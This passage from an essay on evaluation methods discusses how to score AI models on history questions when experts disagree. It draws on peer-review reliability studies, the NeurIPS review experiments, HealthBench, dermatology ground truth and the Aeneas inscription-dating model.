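Many studies of peer review report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average ICC of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17.

Grant reviewers agree about as little. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that the ICC of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps, by a standard formula in which r is the ICC of one review and k is the number of reviews:

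reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The funder with the highest ICC would need eight reviews per application to reach an ICC of 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, and the funder with the lowest would need 14. Few history projects could find 14 people qualified to judge one argument.

The ICC can be low even when reviewers give similar scores. The funder with the lowest ICC also had the smallest average differences between reviewers, about half a point on a seven-point scale. Its applications all received similar scores, so small differences between reviewers were large compared with the differences between applications.

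Reviewers' stable habits, such as harshness or carelessness, explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that experts may notice more issues on which informed people differ, though the experts may also have received the harder applications. Disagreement was highest in the humanities. However, Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, found that reviews at the Austrian Science Fund were most reliable in the humanities. The two studies used different measures, and it remains unclear whether historians disagree more than scientists.

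### The same papers, reviewed twice

The most direct way to measure disagreement is to repeat the whole review. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has done this twice, each time sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers in 2021. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

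Physicians who evaluate medical AI disagree at a similar rate. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a given criterion. In most cases two physicians judged the same answer, and they split on 22.5% of the cases. The kappa values in this table are calculated from the published counts and rates, and the HealthBench value is approximate.

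| Experts | Share of verdicts that split | Split expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS committees, 2014 | 25.9% | 38.7% | 0.33 |
| NeurIPS committees, 2021 | 23.0% | 35.1% | 0.34 |
| HealthBench physicians | 22.5% | 35.4% | 0.36 |

Two historians with a kappa of 0.375 would therefore agree about as much as these experts. If a model agrees with a historian at that level, the result may mean only that the model agrees with historians as much as they agree with each other.

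Repeating reviews takes a lot of work, so Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used nine years of public scores from another conference, ICLR, to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed. The estimate was 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. The method seems to underestimate disagreement somewhat. Under its main settings, it predicted 21.9% for the 2021 experiment, but the actual figure was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers.

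Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the area chairs, who had overseen the reviews, why the committees disagreed, and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In another 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Some splits did come from an error, such as one committee missing a faulty proof. In 24 cases, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions, so unanimity on a small panel is weaker evidence than it looks.

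The HealthBench results are more useful for reducing disagreement. The verdicts split 28.0% of the time when a separate group of physicians had found that the case lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They split 13.4% of the time when the medicine itself was uncertain, hardly more than the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Physicians can evidently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, and historians might do the same for an open question about the Great Fear. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so a better packet of documents won't remove most of it.

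Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because individual reviewers are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Organizers of a history review could test for this by showing reviewers a few of the same claims again some weeks later. If a reviewer often reverses a verdict without new evidence, their disagreement with other reviewers isn't reliable evidence of a scholarly dispute.

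### Two verdicts, with the evidence in between

Letting reviewers talk until they agree is a poor way to settle a split. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) compares scores before and after authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers. In 2025 the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. To isolate the effect of this convergence, the researchers simulated similar score changes without adding any information about the papers. The correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The simulation leaves out the mistakes that real discussions can correct, but at NeurIPS in 2021 the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

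A better procedure keeps the reviewers apart and passes evidence between them:

1. Each reviewer gives a verdict and a level of confidence on every claim, without seeing anyone else's. The organizers save these verdicts permanently.
2. For each split, both reviewers write down their reasons, with the document and passage, and say what would change their minds.
3. A coordinator passes the passages and reasons to the other reviewer, without names or overall marks.
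4. Each reviewer gives a second verdict independently. Anyone who changes a verdict names the evidence or the clarified criterion that led to the change.

Here is how the 20 splits about the Albany merchant might come out:

| What settled the split | Claims | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer had misread a page | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| The criterion was unclear | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| One reviewer knew a relevant document | 4 | 1 | 3 |
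| Nothing did | 4 | – | – |

Including the claims they agreed on from the start, the reviewers accepted 78 claims, rejected 18 and still disagreed on four. The report on the model should give all three numbers, along with both sides' reasons on the disputed claims. Counting each disputed claim as half right would give a score of 80%, which is close to 78% but hides the disagreement. A third reviewer could break each tie, but that would show only what one more specialist thinks.

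Comparing two reviewers' judgments, like cross-checking transcriptions, won't catch a mistake that both make. A coordinator should therefore also send back a sample of the claims they agreed on and ask each reviewer to point to the supporting passage.

### Scoring against a spread of answers

If experts are evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, an expert has a 50% chance of matching the answer key, the same as a coin toss. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the general point that when the right answers are very uncertain, accuracy may not distinguish an expert from someone who answers at random. History benchmarks have mostly avoided the problem by discarding such questions, but dermatologists have a way to keep them.

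In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied models that diagnose skin conditions from photographs, choosing from 419 possibilities. Several dermatologists had ranked the likely conditions for each case. The usual method gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place, then treats the condition with the highest total as the right answer.

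In one case, six dermatologists mostly suspected either a hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, or a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. If tied diagnoses each get full points, hemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.3, so the answer key lists only hemangioma and omits the possible cancer.

Stutz and colleagues instead treat the six opinions as limited evidence about how plausible each condition is. A statistical model generates 1,000 sets of plausibilities compatible with those opinions. Some rank hemangioma first and others melanoma. A diagnostic model's score is the share of these sets whose top condition is on the diagnostic model's short list.

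| | Three conditions listed | Score with one right answer | Score with the spread kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Atypical nevus, hemangioma, melanocytic nevus | 100% | 70% |
| Model B | Hemangioma, melanocytic nevus, melanoma | 100% | 100% |

Both AI models listed hemangioma, but only B would have warned the patient about cancer, and the usual evaluation method doesn't distinguish between them. A second statistical model scored B at 99% and the other AI model at 52%. The exact scores depend on the statistical assumptions, but B was well ahead both times. Across the whole dataset, at least a quarter of the cases were significantly uncertain, and the usual method typically overestimated accuracy.

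The method assumes that the experts' errors are independent, which may not be true of historians who trained under the same supervisor. The results also depend on how much the tester trusts the experts. Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of trust levels, and a history panel could do the same.

A tester can see how an individual expert would score by leaving one expert out of the answer key and scoring that expert against it. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses cases that three dermatologists had reviewed, so that the models could be compared with an individual dermatologist. The public data had merged the three lists of diagnoses without recording who wrote which, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. Historians can avoid this problem by storing each reviewer's verdict separately.

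### Probabilities instead of votes

Historians rarely give ranked lists, but they can give probabilities, which are more informative than votes. If ten historians each think that a later date for a text is 60% likely, all ten will vote for it, and the result will look certain. The individual estimates are worth keeping as well as the average, because five historians at 90% and five at 30% also average 60%, but they are deeply divided, while the first ten agree that the date is uncertain.

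A simple penalty for the model is the squared difference between its probability and the panel's average. If the panel's average probability for the later date is 60%, a model that also gives 60% has no penalty, one that gives 50% has a penalty of 0.01, and one that gives 100% has a penalty of 0.16.

Scoring a model against the panel's judgments rewards it for matching the panel, which isn't the same as being calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely turn out to be true. Calibration can only be measured on questions with known answers, including disputes that a later find has settled. Mixing such questions into the test also discourages a model from hedging on everything. On a settled question, the penalty is 0.25 for an answer of 50%, but only 0.0025 for giving 95% to the right answer.

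For a written answer, reviewers should also mark whether the model describes the positions specialists currently hold, gives the best evidence for each, and names something that would decide between them. A model could copy a 60% estimate from a survey article, but explaining which missing document matters and why would be harder.

### Aeneas and the date of an emperor's inscription

Google DeepMind's Aeneas, which *Nature* published in July 2025, is a specialized model for Latin inscriptions. It suggests missing text, a place of origin and a date, and it finds parallels, meaning other inscriptions with similar wording or origins. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 176,000 inscriptions and gives these results:

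| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Restore a gap of up to ten characters | The right text was among 20 suggestions 73% of the time |
| Restore a gap of unknown length | 58% of the time |
| Choose among 62 Roman provinces | 72% correct |
| Estimate the date | Within 13 years of historians' date ranges |

These figures rest on different kinds of ground truth. When a tester hides letters from a complete text, the right answer is certain, but a date range is often a historian's judgment from style and wording. The 13-year figure therefore partly measures how well Aeneas reproduces historians' dating habits.

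In the trial, 23 historians worked on 60 inscriptions, first alone and then with help from Aeneas. According to The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist That Can Date and Decode Ancient Latin*, their dates were off by an average of 31 years working alone and 14 years with the parallels. Aeneas alone was off by 13. Historians using Aeneas did best at restoration and place of origin. Scimex's *AI could help us decipher fragmented ancient texts* adds that the historians found the context Aeneas suggested useful in 90% of cases, and that their confidence rose by 44%.

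The historians first answered alone, which was a good design because two historians who have seen the same parallels from Aeneas are no longer independent. If they then agree on a date, they may agree because of Aeneas.

The researchers also tried Aeneas on a contested question, the date of the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements. Aeneas gave a distribution with a smaller peak at 10–1 BCE and a larger one at 10–20 CE, matching the two main views among historians. Alison Cooley, a co-author who examined the result, says in the University of Warwick's *AI meets antiquity* that Aeneas "hedged its bets".

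The two peaks are a much better answer than a single date, because their average could have fallen in the first decade CE, which neither side favors. One inscription can't validate using Aeneas for such tasks, although another co-author, Thea Sommerschield, says in Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription* that this result does. Aeneas learned from dates that historians had assigned, so the two peaks could reflect either real ambiguity in the language or the habits of the people who dated similar texts. A stronger test would use many inscriptions that name a datable official, with the name hidden. The true date should fall within Aeneas's 80% range about 80% of the time, and uncontested inscriptions should mostly get a single peak.

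The two views may also be compatible, because Augustus could have drafted the text early and revised it near his death in 14 CE. Unlike a distribution over single dates, a written answer could express that possibility and name a find that would help, such as a datable quotation from an earlier version.

### When the consensus is wrong

All of these methods use current experts as the standard, so a model can lose marks for being right before the experts are. In 1430, ten years before Valla's proof, a panel of scholars would probably have judged the Donation of Constantine genuine. A model that called it a forgery would have scored badly, and keeping the spread of the panel's answers would have helped only if a panelist already had doubts.

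Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point about peer review. Two committees that accepted papers based on their number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence also see some value in inconsistency, since it can keep reviewers from rejecting the same kind of paper every time. Among 414 papers accepted in 2014, they found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citation counts seven years later. There was a correlation among rejected papers, which suggests that reviewers were better at recognizing weak work than at picking out the best. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but reviewers could easily fail to recognize the value of an original reading of an archive in the same way.

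Reviewers can grade the evidence separately from the conclusion. Even a scholar who believed the Donation of Constantine was authentic could have checked Lorenzo Valla's examples of late Latin in it. Reviewers can check whether the cited passages say what the model claims and whether the accepted view explains them equally well. If the passages support the claim and the accepted view explains them less well, the model's reading should go forward for further testing, whatever the reviewers think of its conclusion. Keeping minority verdicts and the reasons for them also lets a later reviewer rescore the answer when new evidence appears.

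It can also be reasonable to distrust an answer that contradicts the consensus, because most such answers may be wrong. Suppose models produce 1,000 readings that contradict the accepted view, and 20 are right. Reviewers who check the evidence approve 60% of the right readings and 5% of the wrong ones. They will approve 12 right readings and 49 wrong ones, and reject eight right ones. About one in five approved readings is right, compared with one in 50 before the check. This large improvement justifies ordering some files, but not accepting an approved reading without further evidence.

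Better reviewing could reduce the number of correct readings that receive low marks, but not to zero. Some correct readings depend on a document that nobody has found or a method that nobody has developed, so no panel can recognize them as correct from the evidence it has. A low mark for such a reading means that it lacks support in present scholarship, and the published score should be labeled that way.
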